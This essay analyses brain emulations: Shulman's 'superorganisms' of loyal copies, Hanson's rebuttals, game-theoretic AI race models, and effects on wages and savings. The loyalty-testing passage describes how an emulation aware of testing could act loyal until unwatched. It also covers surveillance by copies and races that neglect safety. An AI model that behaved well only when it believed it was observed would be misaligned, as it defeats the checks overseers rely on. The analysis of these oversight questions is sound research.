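Shulman's 2010 paper describes how a project could make its emulations loyal instead of having to find loyal people to emulate, starting with a way to make them more productive. People work best when they are rested and interested, but for much of the day they are neither. A project could save an emulation at its peak, start a fresh copy for each short task, and delete the copy when the task was done. Shulman guessed that this might increase output severalfold for jobs that take less than about an hour. For longer jobs, the project could save a new version after the emulation had learned the background, then use copies of that version for each part of the work.

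The project could train emulations in a similar way, by teaching thousands of copies with different methods, keeping the best performer as the template for the next round and deleting the others. It could also alter the software to imitate the effects of drugs or brain surgery. Shulman expected most of these alterations to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. These methods all require either emulations who accept deletion or an owner who can impose it.

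The project can select for loyalty by the same procedure. Testers would give copies psychological examinations and staged temptations, and inspect the running software for signs of each copy's motives. A saved state that passed could supply any number of workers who start with the same motives. Experience might change those motives, so each copy would work for a short period before being replaced by a fresh one from the same saved state.

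Repeated testing could let the project put a lower upper bound on the rate of disloyalty than any employer of humans can. If 1,000 copies each face a realistic temptation and none gives in, the project can be about 95 per cent confident that the true rate of betrayal is below 3 in 1,000. Lowering that bound to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a betrayal, which cheap copies would make affordable. But the calculation is valid only if the emulation can't tell a test from a real chance to betray the project. Someone who knew before her scan that the project tested its emulations would have reason to behave loyally until she was sure she wasn't being watched.

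Shulman argued that some people already have values that would make them accept deletion. A soldier willing to die once for her country might be willing to do so many times if other copies could take up her life's projects. Even a selfish person might want her copies to care for one another, because if she is about to become two people and cares equally about both, she would not want them to waste resources fighting. Copies with such values could form the groups that Shulman called superorganisms.

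He expected superorganisms to outcompete other emulations because competition would push wages down to the cost of hardware. A group that got even modestly more work out of each machine could then pay a higher rent, and individuals who insisted on their own survival could not afford the hardware. A superorganism could also limit its own numbers. If a group trained a better accountant, uncontrolled copying would drive that accountant's wage to the minimum and leave nothing to repay the cost of training. Members who shared the group's aims would limit their copying without legal enforcement.

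Competition between countries would add to the pressure. If economies doubled every few weeks, a country that banned self-sacrificing emulations might fall behind within a few months. Shulman also imagined a war in which the side that strikes first wins but loses 90 per cent of its population to retaliation. Ordinary individuals would each face a 90 per cent chance of death, but a superorganism could treat the losses much like its everyday deletions and replace the dead once it had built or captured more hardware.

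A government could assign a trusted copy to watch each resident and replace the watchers before they developed doubts. This surveillance might protect a liberal constitution or make a dictatorship permanent. Two states that distrust each other could also enforce a treaty with joint inspection teams made up of copies loyal to each side. The inspectors would be allowed to send only short public messages, and the states would return them to their saved condition after every visit so that they carried no military secrets home. With enough such agreements, separate superorganisms could form a singleton and stop the competition that might otherwise force everyone to accept risky changes to their minds.

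Whether this outcome is good would depend largely on what the original saved copies valued. Shulman therefore advised selecting early emulations for benevolent character, testing them for it, and cultivating it in them. A project with a long lead would have time to do this carefully, but one with rivals a few weeks behind would be tempted to copy the first capable person who agreed.

### Does Hanson's reply succeed?

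Hanson answered the paper in *Shulman On Superorgs*. He observed that the parts of one brain share values more closely than the members of a family or species do, and that teams and firms are more united than nations or the world. He inferred that shared values are hard to maintain in large groups. Even if emulations could maintain them more easily, he argued, groups would become only somewhat larger, and there would be no reason to expect one that covers the world. This is an effective answer to the claim that evolution leads to superorganisms in general. It applies less to Shulman's particular method, because no firm or nation has been able to restore its members' earlier opinions.

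Hanson also argued that contracts could provide most of the gains. A copy could agree before its creation to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer support itself. Emulations would need property rights anyway, to protect them from being robbed or enslaved by other people's copies, and extending those rights to members of the same family would cost little. Such contracts could cover the short-lived worker and the training experiments, provided copies keep to the terms when the time comes. They would help less against pirates whom no court can reach, or between two states at war. Shulman had stressed these cases, and Hanson didn't discuss the inspection teams.

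Hanson's best point, which concerns innovation, is that a project loses most of its workers' experience if it keeps returning them to a single saved state. Workers who adapt to different tasks learn different things, and it may be impossible to merge what they have learned into one mind. The copy that is best on average may also be worse at every job than a specialist. Saving a new version after training, as Shulman describes, keeps only what one copy has learned. Hanson also thought that selecting for extreme loyalty might reduce mental agility somewhat, since evolution has already fitted human minds for life in loyal teams.

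Losing experience does little harm to the work of a guard who does the same thing every day, but a lot to a researcher's. Superorganisms are therefore more likely to appear in security, inspection and policing before they appear in research. A project could staff its guard posts with copies of one thoroughly tested person within weeks. But to stay ahead of its rivals, it would also need researchers who remember their earlier discoveries, and the loyalty of those emulations would be the hardest to preserve.

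## Would rival states race and neglect safety?

In "Billion Dollar Bots", his 2008 post in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, James Miller predicted that once it became obvious that cheap emulations were coming, governments would join the competition and spend trillions of dollars on projects modelled on the Manhattan Project. The benefits of winning would be so high that each government would have a selfish reason not to worry much about safety. Miller thought the American and Chinese militaries might fall into a prisoner's dilemma. Both would prefer that everyone slow down, but each would do better by taking huge risks to finish first, whatever the other did.

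Miller gave no payoffs, so the ones in the table are invented. Each government can either race or be careful, which here means testing its emulations and securing its computers before using them. The table shows the payoffs to the government making the choice.

| Own choice | Rival's choice | Payoff if racing is harmless | Payoff if any racing brings a 30% risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 3 | 3 |
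| Racing | Careful | 4 | 2.8 |
| Careful | Racing | 1 | 0.7 |
| Racing | Racing | 2 | 1.4 |

If racing is harmless, each government does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 against a careful rival, and 2 instead of 1 against a racing one. Both governments therefore race and get 2 each, although they would each have got 3 if both had been careful.

Now suppose that any racing, by one government or both, carries a 30 per cent chance of a disaster that leaves both with nothing. Racing against a careful rival is then worth 2.8, so a government that trusts its rival should be careful. If d is the chance of disaster, the change comes where

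4 · (1 − d) = 3

which is a risk of 25 per cent.

### Trust and verification

Above 25 per cent, racing is still the best reply to a rival that races, because a disaster would strike the careful government too. Racing yields 1.4, while being careful yields 0.7. So there are two stable outcomes, one in which both governments are careful and one in which both race. Game theorists call this a coordination game or a trust dilemma. Neither government wants to take advantage of a careful rival, but either might race for fear that the other will.

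A government should be careful if it believes the chance that its rival will be careful is greater than

(1 − d) / (3d)

A state needs to be 78 per cent confident in its rival if the risk of disaster is 30 per cent, and 33 per cent confident if the risk is 50 per cent. But if the risk is 26 per cent, just over the threshold, it needs to be 95 per cent confident, so a danger of that size would do little to prevent a race.

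Verification can help on either side of the threshold, but for different reasons. Suppose racing is harmless and inspectors have a chance k of catching a secret race early enough for the other government to join in. A government that cheats then expects 4 − 2k. If k is above one half, this is less than the 3 it would get if both were careful, so inspection deters cheating. When the risk of disaster is 30 per cent, inspectors only have to reassure each side that the other is being careful. A report that raised a government's confidence of this from 70 to 80 per cent would change its best choice from racing to being careful.

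Governments act on the risk they perceive. If Washington puts the danger at 30 per cent and Beijing puts it at 10, racing looks better to Beijing whatever Washington does, and Washington should race too if it knows this. Avoiding a race requires both governments to believe the danger is high enough that racing is not always the better choice, and each to know that the other believes this.

A shared disaster also makes the bad outcome hard to leave, because a government can't protect itself by holding back. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a game in which reckless players risk only their own earnings. If players must be either always safe or always unsafe, mutual safety becomes stable once that risk reaches about 52 per cent, and above about 92 per cent it is the only stable outcome. The shared disaster in the table has no such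 upper threshold, but it would if a second racer added to the danger. If each racer independently brought a risk of more than 50 per cent, a government would do better to be careful even if its rival raced.

### The Racing to the Precipice model

Real projects can cut safety by varying amounts. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013; published in *AI and Society* in 2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modeled this for artificial intelligence and suggested that the model could apply to other technologies where arriving first brings a large advantage.

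In the model, n teams compete. Each has a capability c, drawn uniformly between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is c − s, and the highest score wins. A team with capability 0.8 and safety 0.5 scores 0.3, so it loses to a team with capability 0.6 and safety 0.2, which scores 0.4.

The winner's project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing team, where e is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everyone. Teams don't mind who wins if e is 0, but a rival's success is as bad as a disaster if e is 1.

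How much skipping safety precautions helps a team win depends on μ. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which restates the model, μ stands for how hard the technology is to build compared with how hard it is to make fully safe. Abandoning every precaution adds one point to a team's score. That point could decide almost any race if μ is 0.5, but would often make no difference to who wins if μ is 10.

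Armstrong and colleagues find a Nash equilibrium under each of three assumptions about what the teams know. In a Nash equilibrium, no team could do better by changing only its own choice.

If no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, all choose the same safety level. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s · e, so the expected gain is ε · s · e/μ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in those cases it has added ε to the risk of disaster, at an expected cost of ε/n. The gain and the cost balance when

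s = μ / (e · n)

If this comes to more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses

s = c / (e · n − e + 1)

again up to a maximum of 1. Weak teams gamble because they would rarely win otherwise. The most capable team still wins, since the others don't cut their safety by enough to overtake it.

If all capabilities are public, only the gap Δ between the two best teams matters. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must choose a safety level below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Letting the leader win is worth s · (1 − e). The leader can therefore afford a safety level of

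s = Δ / e

and no more. A safer leader would tempt the runner-up to undercut it.

Under this last formula, a leader facing maximum enmity can be completely safe only if its gap is at least 1, which is as much as a rival could gain by dropping every precaution. In 2008, Miller hoped the United States would have this kind of advantage, one so large that China would not try to win and the American military could go slowly. Given China's growth rate, he doubted that humanity would be so lucky.

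### What the model predicts

Armstrong and colleagues plot the risk of disaster for two and five teams, at enmities of 1 and 0.5. The table gives the values their formulas produce when μ is 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows its own | All capabilities are public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
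| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Two teams with maximum enmity both choose a safety level of one half if they know nothing about capabilities, so the risk is 50 per cent. If each team instead knows its own capability, it chooses a safety level equal to half that capability. The more capable team has an average capability of two thirds and so an average safety level of one third, which leaves a 67 per cent risk.

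Lower enmity reduces the risk in every version of the model. Armstrong and colleagues suggest building trust, sharing discoveries and merging projects. Hanson noted in the 2008 debate that firms owning large shares in each other may mind less if a rival wins. Two states could get a similar effect by taking stakes in each other's emulation projects. If that cut their enmity from 1 to 0.5, the risk when capabilities are public would fall from 67 to 42 per cent.

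Adding teams usually raises the risk, but can lower it when each team knows only its own capability. In that case, weak teams take most of the risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many competitors. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to about 1.3 per cent.

Surprisingly, the teams in the model are safest when they know least about their own and each other's capabilities. A team that knows it is weak has more reason to gamble, and a leader that knows its rivals' capabilities can see when one is close. The case for verification still holds, because it depends on governments knowing whether their rivals are being careful, not how capable they are. An ideal inspector would report that an emulation laboratory was testing its software properly without revealing how soon it would succeed, though the test results might give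 that away. Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy about capabilities can make it harder to build trust.

Nobody knows the right values of μ and e for any real technology, so the percentages are not forecasts. The model also doesn't let teams leave the race or make an agreement. It still gives a reason to ask how much time a project would gain by neglecting safety. If computers are the last missing technology, emulation projects can run tests while they wait for cheaper chips. But skipping the tests could let a project start using its emulations months sooner if cell models come last.

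### What would "unsafe" mean for emulation?

The Racing to the Precipice model assumes that a disaster harms every team equally, but many possible emulation failures would harm some more than others.

A government would have a selfish reason to test its emulations, at least for faults that would appear soon, because those faults would hurt the government itself. Yudkowsky warned that emulations of people who seemed nice at first might slowly go insane, all in the same way. If that happened to a government that had given a million copies of one officer control of its weapons, all million would become unstable. But a government in a hurry might accept a fault that it expected to take ten years to develop.

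Insecure hardware would also hurt the winner, because a rival could steal the emulations and catch up. A theft would reduce the winning government's lead, but the stolen copies might spend subjective centuries in captivity. The government would probably budget for security based only on its own loss.

Abuse of the first emulations would hardly slow a government down. Yudkowsky objected that the shortcuts Hanson expected engineers to try on early emulations involved torture and murder. Hanson replied that experimenting on a willing emulation, or on yourself, isn't obviously unethical. Even if Yudkowsky is right, the emulations' suffering doesn't reduce the government's chance of winning the race unless they can resist or other volunteers hear about it.

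A regime might also use loyal copies to police its citizens and threaten its neighbours. This could be a dictator's reason for pursuing the project, so it should not be counted as a disaster for the winner in that case. An elected government, however, should count it as a disaster if it expects its successors to misuse the copies.

The threshold in the earlier example shows how much this matters. Suppose that a disaster would destroy only a fraction f of what the racing government stands to gain. Racing against a careful rival then stops paying only if

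d · f > 0.25

A disaster that would wipe out half of a state's gains would deter it from racing only if the risk exceeded 50 per cent, and one that would wipe out less than a quarter would not deter it even if the disaster were certain. By this calculation, most of the dangers peculiar to emulation leave Miller's prisoner's dilemma in place. A war over the technology could more plausibly ruin both sides.

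### Comparisons with advanced AI

Two analyses of rivalry over advanced AI disagree about whether states are trapped in a race. Neither is evidence about emulation, but both show which assumptions the answer depends on.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman 2024) argues that the assumptions behind calls for the United States to race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds people at nearly all mental tasks, also make racing extremely dangerous. Those assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational, well informed and concerned above all with survival. A rival who expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack the project before it was finished. If spies could steal the work, the rival would keep pace instead. A system able to defeat any army would also be a mortal threat to its makers if they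 lost control of it. Even if they kept control, the few people in charge could overpower their own democracy.

Katzke and Futerman conclude that states face a trust dilemma. In their illustration, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and its rival gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. They therefore think verification could work even if it were far from perfect.

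They also describe a case in which racing is rational. Suppose the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. If the United States regards Chinese dominance as no better than extinction, it should build its own. Restraint makes sense only if it lowers the chance that the rival will build a superintelligence.

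RAND, an American research organisation where two mathematicians devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950, has published a more neutral model. Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, suppose that one of two countries is certain to develop the technology. The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B. If either accelerates at the expense of safety, both pay a cost c. A careful country has a chance x, less than one half, of beating one that accelerates. The countries face a prisoner's dilemma if

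(0.5 − x) · (A − B) > c

and a coordination game if the cost is larger than the left-hand side. As an illustration, let A be 100, B be 20 and x be 0.2. Accelerating alone then brings an expected gain of 24. If the shared cost is 10, both countries accelerate. If it is 30, mutual care becomes stable, but so does mutual acceleration.

Abraham and colleagues also consider a race that lasts for many rounds, with benefits along the way. Let p be the chance that the technology does not arrive in a given round, C what each country earns in that round if both are careful, and F what it earns by accelerating alone. If the countries commit themselves to one strategy for the whole race, mutual care is stable when

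((1 − p) / p) · ((0.5 − x) · (A − B) − c) < C − F

If the shared cost is 10 and the chance of arrival is 10 per cent each year, the left-hand side is about 1.6. Mutual care would then be stable if it earned each country at least that much more per year than racing alone would. For emulation, the extra gain might come from sharing brain maps for medical research.

Repetition does less to encourage restraint if everyone knows when the race will end. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma with a known last round, neither side has a reason to hold back in that round. Restraint in the round before then can't be rewarded, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. States could face this problem if computing power is the last technology needed for emulation and computer prices make emulation's arrival predictable.

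The analyses differ in emphasis mainly because they treat danger differently. Abraham and colleagues keep the prize and the shared cost separate, so a government can believe that the prize is large and the cost modest. Katzke and Futerman argue that the two rise together, because any system powerful enough to be worth racing for would also provoke attacks and be disastrous if it escaped control. In RAND's terms, they claim that c is always larger than the gain from racing alone. Abraham and colleagues mention a link between costs and rewards only as a possible extension. They think incentives will keep favouring acceleration until countries can coordinate based on a shared understanding of the risks.

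Katzke and Futerman's argument applies to emulation only if governments believe that a lead could become lasting military dominance, which Hanson and Shulman disputed. If governments do believe this, a plant with thousands of microscopes scanning human brains would be an obvious target. It would also be relatively easy to inspect. Katzke and Futerman cite the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who argue that arms control works best when inspectors can distinguish military from civilian uses and the technology is not integrated into the rest of society. Cell models would be much harder to inspect than a scanning plant, because a military laboratory and a hospital could use the same equations.

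Caring about the future may not be enough on its own to prevent a race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models two firms that choose their speed of development at every moment. In its model, slowing down is easier to sustain when the firms care more about the future, when disaster is more likely and when safety research advances faster. But the firms can still race even if safety research moves almost as fast as they do. Governments that care more about the future would be better placed to slow down together, though each would still need to expect the other to do it.

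### Is there a race to win?

Hanson rejected the premise of Miller's argument, replying, "There need not be a 'race' to 'win'." In "Total Tech Wars", a post from the same debate, he argued that people can describe any large new technology as a war, since some will gain more than others. He wrote that governments have wasted a great deal of money trying to win technological races, and that they tend to overestimate both the advantage of being first and the harm of coming second.

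Under RAND's formula, such a mistake could cause a race. Suppose the second country would receive 80, because it could soon copy the technology, but both governments believe it would receive only 20. With a shared cost of 10, the true gain from racing alone is 6, so mutual care would be stable. But the governments think the gain is 24, so both race.

Yudkowsky answered that some technologies favour a single winner whatever people believe. He distinguished three kinds of technology. With the first, nobody can pull far ahead even if rivals refuse to share. With the second, one side will dominate unless rivals share. With the third, one side may be able to dominate even if they do share. He thought fear could be self-fulfilling only with the second kind, where it stops rivals from sharing. He placed AI in the third.

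The transition to emulation could take different forms, depending on which of the required technologies comes last. Hanson himself accepted that if cell models came last, the group that made the breakthrough might treat the situation as total war and use its new wealth to gain an overwhelming military advantage. A government that expected this kind of breakthrough would have better grounds for Miller's fears than one that was only waiting for chips to get cheaper.

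Miller replied by asking what John von Neumann, a founder of game theory, would do. Von Neumann had advocated a first strike on the Soviet Union. His example shows that a brilliant strategist can conclude that war is the best choice, but the American government did not take his advice. Shulman thought there were two ways out of an unstable arms race over a winner-take-all technology: treaties backed by inspection, or trust in the leading developer's motives. He preferred the treaties.

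It is unclear whether any state is pursuing human emulation as a strategic programme. The Human Brain Project and the American effort to map part of a mouse brain are public research, and neither is evidence that a government wants emulated workers or soldiers. Miller and Hanson discussed hypothetical projects, and the formal models concern AI, so they don't show whether such a programme exists. A military would also have reasons to keep one secret. Miller expected the large spending to start only once it was obvious that cheap emulations were possible, and researchers have yet to produce a convincing emulation of a fly.

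## What would workers, savers and candidates for scanning do?

Most people, who would have no part in a race between governments, would experience the transition as a change in what their work is worth. That change could start when a stranger agrees to be copied.

In 1994, Hanson worked through the decision using the example of a contract lawyer considering whether to be emulated. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She would keep her job, her spouse and her possessions, while the copy would start with only her memories and skills. If she doesn't care whether more people like her exist, she need only consider whether the copy would find its life worth living. The copy could even borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its wages.

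Suppose, with invented numbers, that contract lawyers earn $150,000 a year and that each emulation costs $6,000 a year to run, made up of $5,000 for hardware, including loan interest, and $1,000 for its other needs. The first copy of a lawyer has $144,000 a year left over. Each further copy adds to the supply of lawyers and lowers the wage a little, but a copy made when the wage is $20,000 still has $14,000 left over. A lawyer who requires only that her copies can cover their costs will keep agreeing to new ones until the wage reaches $6,000, a fall of 96 per cent.

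She agrees to another copy as long as

w ≥ h + m

where w is the wage, h the cost of hardware and m the least a copy must have left over. Her m can include more than necessities. It rises if she dislikes the extra competition and falls if she would enjoy the company. A lawyer who wanted each copy to have $95,000 to spend would stop when the wage reached $100,000. A colleague content with $15,000 would go on until it reached $20,000, and one content with $1,000 would take it down to $6,000. The least demanding lawyer therefore sets the wage for all the others, provided she is good at the job. A copy that needs $9,000 a year but does the work of two lawyers can undercut her.

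If clients always spent the same total on contract law, a wage 25 times lower would support 25 times as many lawyers. Their number would grow from 100,000 to 2.5 million, nearly all of them copies of one woman. Hanson expects this to take time, because new workers learn much of a job from colleagues, and at first most of those colleagues would be human. Humans would keep their jobs longer in trades without an emulated specialist, but a copy could borrow money to learn such a trade. Three years of study would cost $18,000 at these prices, or $18 per copy if the trained worker were then copied a thousand times.

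### Why the lawyers could not agree to stop

The lawyers would all earn more if they stopped copying themselves while wages were high. But suppose ten of them agree to stop and one secretly makes 100 copies. In a trade of 100,000 lawyers, 100 more barely lower the wage, and together the copies earn $14.4 million a year more than they cost. Hanson's prediction requires only that there be too many willing emulations for them to conspire effectively to keep wages up.

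If a family of copies cheats on a minimum wage, none of its members has a reason to report it. *The Hanson-Hughes Debate on "The Crack of a Future Dawn"* (Hanson and Hughes, 2007) discusses a case in which hardware costs $1 a year and the legal wage is $100. A businessman who needs 10,000 workers can hire them for $1 million, or run 10,000 copies of himself for $10,000 plus the cost of hiding the computers. Hanson used the case to show that a legal minimum wage would tempt people to cheat, but a private wage pact would be even harder to enforce, because its members would have no right to inspect each other's machines.

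A single family of copies could limit its own numbers more easily, as Shulman's superorganisms would. If only one suitable lawyer had agreed to be scanned, her copies could keep their wage just low enough to undercut human lawyers. If a second lawyer agreed, this arrangement would end unless the two families of copies could trust each other.

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects almost all wages to be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities by the time 1,000 scanned people compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful ways to tweak emulated minds. With hardware at $5,000, that would allow a wage of up to $20,000, so the lawyers' pay might fall by 87 per cent instead of 96. A reviewer of the book on the Bayesian Investor blog asks whether emulations would earn 50 per cent more than subsistence or only 1 per cent more, and thinks Hanson hints at the higher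 figure. If subsistence is $6,000 a year, an emulation would have $3,000 a year of spending money at 50 per cent and $60 at 1 per cent. The difference matters a great deal to the emulations, but a human lawyer couldn't live on either wage in a rich country.

A thousand people is about one in 8 million of those now alive. The estimate is Hanson's judgement about a market that has never existed, but even if it were wrong by a factor of a hundred, most workers would still have no influence over the result.

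### Who would accept an early scan?

Someone who wanted to found a large family of copies would have good reason to be scanned early. Suppose a candidate's contract gives her a tenth of whatever her copies earn above their costs. A thousand copies working for a year at close to $150,000 each would bring her about $14 million. If she signs the same contract after the wage has fallen to $6,000, she gets nothing, because her copies earn no more than their costs.

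Early families would also be hard to displace because employers would already know how their copies work. Hanson expects the few families that supply most labour to know each other very well and to discriminate against less common ones, so an equally talented newcomer might get no work.

People who are scanned early risk losing their remaining years, because the scan destroys the brain. If it works 80 per cent of the time, a healthy woman of 40 who expects to live another 45 years loses nine of them on average, while someone with six months left loses about five weeks. These figures assume that the candidate regards the emulation as herself. If she thinks of it as somebody else with her memories, she will regard the rest of her life as lost even when the scan succeeds.

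The old and the terminally ill would therefore have the least to lose from being scanned. Hanson thought that many of the first emulations might be cryonics patients, people frozen after legal death in the hope of later revival, if permission to experiment on their brains was easier to get. He suggested that these patients might want to give explicit consent. But he expects the first scans to be mostly of people at the peak of their careers, who are usually in good health. A leading programmer with a fatal diagnosis would have little to lose and would be valuable to an employer as an emulation, so projects would have an incentive to look for people like her.

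Healthy people who doubt they would survive the scan would wait, as would anyone who can live on investments. A rich person could wait until the procedure was reliable, then become an emulation and refuse to be copied, which Hanson thinks would make her effectively immortal. Young people might also do well to wait, since he expects later scans to favour those better able to learn. He advises would-be founders to be either very productive when the emulation era starts or at the ideal young age and full of promise, though nobody can plan for that without knowing the date. He also tells them to ask whether they would value a hard and alien life, and whether they get along with people like themselves.

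An early advantage might not last. Hanson expects minds to become inflexible after a few subjective centuries, and at a thousand times human speed an emulation would live through 300 years in less than four months. A family of copies could start again from a copy saved earlier, but it would lose whatever the later copies had learned, and younger people could compete for its work.

A myopic worker would probably not consider a scan until she lost her job, when it would get her only a $6,000 wage. A far-sighted worker would have to decide while her job is safe and the procedure is at its most dangerous. Early volunteers would therefore probably be rare, but Hanson estimates that a thousand would be plenty.

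### Two households

People who stay human would need something to live on besides wages. Suppose, using invented figures, that two households have $2 million each, counting the present value of their future earnings. Wages then lose 96 per cent of their value, and other assets double.

| | Household relying on wages | Diversified household |
|---|---|---|
| Future wages before | $1,800,000 | $1,000,000 |
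| Other assets before | $200,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Future wages after | $72,000 | $40,000 |
| Other assets after | $400,000 | $2,000,000 |
| Total after | $472,000 | $2,040,000 |

If s is the share of a household's wealth that consists of future wages, the change multiplies its total wealth by

2 − 1.96 · s

A household breaks even when s is about 51 per cent. Most retired people with savings are well below that figure, and most people starting a career are far above it. Hedging would therefore help young people most, although they have the least savings to hedge with.

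The two households together end up with $2.5 million instead of $4 million, although Hanson expects the world's total wealth to rise. The gains go to whoever owns what emulations need. A copy spends $5,000 of its $6,000 wage on hardware, so shares in computer makers or in firms that lend to emulations would be a natural hedge. In 1994 Hanson wrote that most humans would get richer if they all held about the same mix of assets, including such shares, and if enough of the emulations' wages went to repaying loans.

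The household relying on wages would also break even if its other assets grew nearly tenfold. This would take a little over three months if they kept pace with an economy that doubled every month. But they might not keep pace, and the household would have to pay for food and rent in the meantime without selling much of them.

Some assets would lose value. Hanson argued that interest rates should rise as faster emulations find ways to make wealth grow faster, and higher rates reduce the price of existing bonds. A 30-year bond paying 4 per cent would lose about four-fifths of its price if market rates rose to 20 per cent. A house near the law firms that once employed its owners might also lose value, even if land generally became more expensive. In an interview with The World Transformed, Hanson recommended preparing for a sudden fall in wages and a sudden rise in the return on capital and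 real estate. A saver following this advice would still need to spread her money widely, because she can't know which firms or cities will benefit.

### Why few people would hedge

To match the diversified household, the one relying on wages would have to exchange $800,000 of its future earnings for other assets. Hanson proposed letting people trade fractions of their future wages for shares in mutual funds. Hardly anyone can do this today, and buyers would worry that a lawyer who had sold half her future wages would work less hard. He advised people who can't diversify to save more, but saving $800,000 at $20,000 a year would take 40 years, not counting investment returns.

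Hanson's blog post *Robots Took Most Jobs Insurance* gives other reasons why people might not hedge. Most people own little besides their ability to earn, and they are hard to interest in risks that seem remote, but they would need to arrange the insurance before the danger became obvious. The post is about AI and robots, but the wage risk is the same. Hanson reports that he has long urged the idea on people who say they are very worried about AI and has not persuaded any of them to pursue it. Some people may also expect politicians to rescue them, and if they were right, not hedging would be sensible. In 1994 Hanson predicted that people might fail to diversify and then demand that politicians fix their mistake.

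His plan splits an ordinary investment in two. A contract first defines the event, for example that the share of people in work or looking for it falls from above 35 per cent to below 10 per cent within ten years. A fund then divides each of its shares into a claim that pays only if the event happens by a certain date and a claim that pays only if it doesn't. Workers buy the first kind and investors buy the second. Because actual shares back both claims, nobody has to trust an insurance company to survive the crash.

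Suppose a share would be worth $200 after the event and $100 otherwise, and investors put the chance of the event at 5 per cent. Ignoring interest and any premium for risk, the workers' claim costs $10 and the investors' claim $95. A worker who spends $10 gets $200 if the event happens and loses the $10 if it doesn't. Hanson suggests that dividing the price of the workers' claim by the price of the whole share would show everyone how likely the event is. In this example the ratio is 9.5 per cent, nearly twice the investors' estimate, because the share is worth more after the event.

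Hanson puts the cost of insuring a $30,000-a-year job against a 1 per cent yearly risk at about $300 a year. That buys a payout of one year's wages. Insuring twenty years' wages would cost $6,000 a year, a fifth of the worker's pay. The $300 policy would be enough only if the payout then grew as fast as Hanson expects the emulation economy to grow. He also warns that regulations may prevent the sale of such claims to workers, and thinks overturning those regulations may be most of the work.

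Even without legal obstacles, workers can't protect each other against a general fall in wages. If a thousand lawyers each swapped a tenth of their future earnings for shares in the others' earnings, those shares would lose value along with their own earnings. Lawyers and plumbers could insure each other if emulations took over law years before plumbing, but not if they took over both at once. Protection has to come from someone who owns assets that will still be valuable after wages fall and who is willing to give them up if that happens.

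Investors would sell these claims cheaply only while they thought the event unlikely. If they came to believe it had a 50 per cent chance, the $10 claim would cost $100. Better forecasts would therefore help workers who bought early and raise the price for everyone else.

### Would wages fall that far?

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, agreed in his 2016 *Book Review* of *The Age of Em* that copying would push wages down to subsistence. Hanson replied in *Alexander on Age of Em* that Alexander accepted nearly all the book's claims about what would happen if cheap emulations came next, and disagreed mainly about how likely that was and how good the resulting world would be.

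A fall across the whole economy needs more explanation than a fall in one trade. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* argues for one in the case of AGI, starting from a standard formula for national output:

Y = A · Lᵃ · Kᵇ

Here L is labour, K is capital and A is the level of technology. In a competitive market, a worker earns roughly what one more worker adds to output, which falls as L grows if K stays the same. If a is 0.6, the number of workers would have to rise about 3,100-fold to cut wages by 96 per cent. If capital grew just as fast and a and b added up to 1, wages would not fall at all. Epoch AI's author calls the argument "not airtight".

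Emulations make the fall in wages more likely because copies are an investment. Hanson expects factories to produce emulated workers as fast as other capital. While a copy that costs $6,000 a year earns $150,000, investors will buy more copies before they buy more offices or tools. They will stop favouring copies only when the wage has fallen close to a copy's cost.

Demand for human workers might last longer in some jobs. In 1994 Hanson thought that janitors would keep their jobs longer than programmers, because early emulations would lack good bodies. He also thought large families of copies would be at a disadvantage in creative trades, where it helps to have people who think differently. In the debate with Hughes, he allowed that a few humans with rare abilities might still earn substantial wages. Customers might also want a human nurse, teacher or musician, and people whose investments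 had doubled could afford one. But a human who needs $60,000 a year would have to persuade them to pay ten times the price of an emulation. A worker could reasonably retrain for such a job to gain a few years, but relying on the job instead of savings would be risky.

People's values are a more serious obstacle. Hanson agreed that few people who would make productive emulations would now accept subsistence wages, but he expected selection to overcome this. The few who would accept could multiply, and investors would look for capable people with extreme and pliable values because they would be the most likely to repay their loans. Alexander similarly described an economy in which the 1 per cent of people who don't mind are copied and the horror of the other 99 per cent makes no difference.

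Far fewer than 1 per cent of people might be willing. Suppose one person in 100 would accept a destructive scan, one in 100 of those would agree to unlimited copying, one in 100 of those would work for the minimum, and one in 1,000 of those had outstanding ability. Only eight people on Earth would qualify, few enough that they might manage to keep a pact to limit copying. But these traits probably go together. Someone relaxed enough about her identity to accept the scan is more likely than most to accept the copying, so the number could be in the thousands.

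Alexander also worried that employers could make emulations willing to work by giving them the equivalent of stimulants or by controlling the reward centres of their brains. Hanson answered that breaks, wandering thoughts and even love help people to work well, so employers would have reason to keep them. His answer applies to jobs that need judgement and cooperation, but is less reassuring about dull, repetitive ones. A candidate would have to consider both the terms she was offered and what later owners might do to her copies.

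### Would savers keep the gains?

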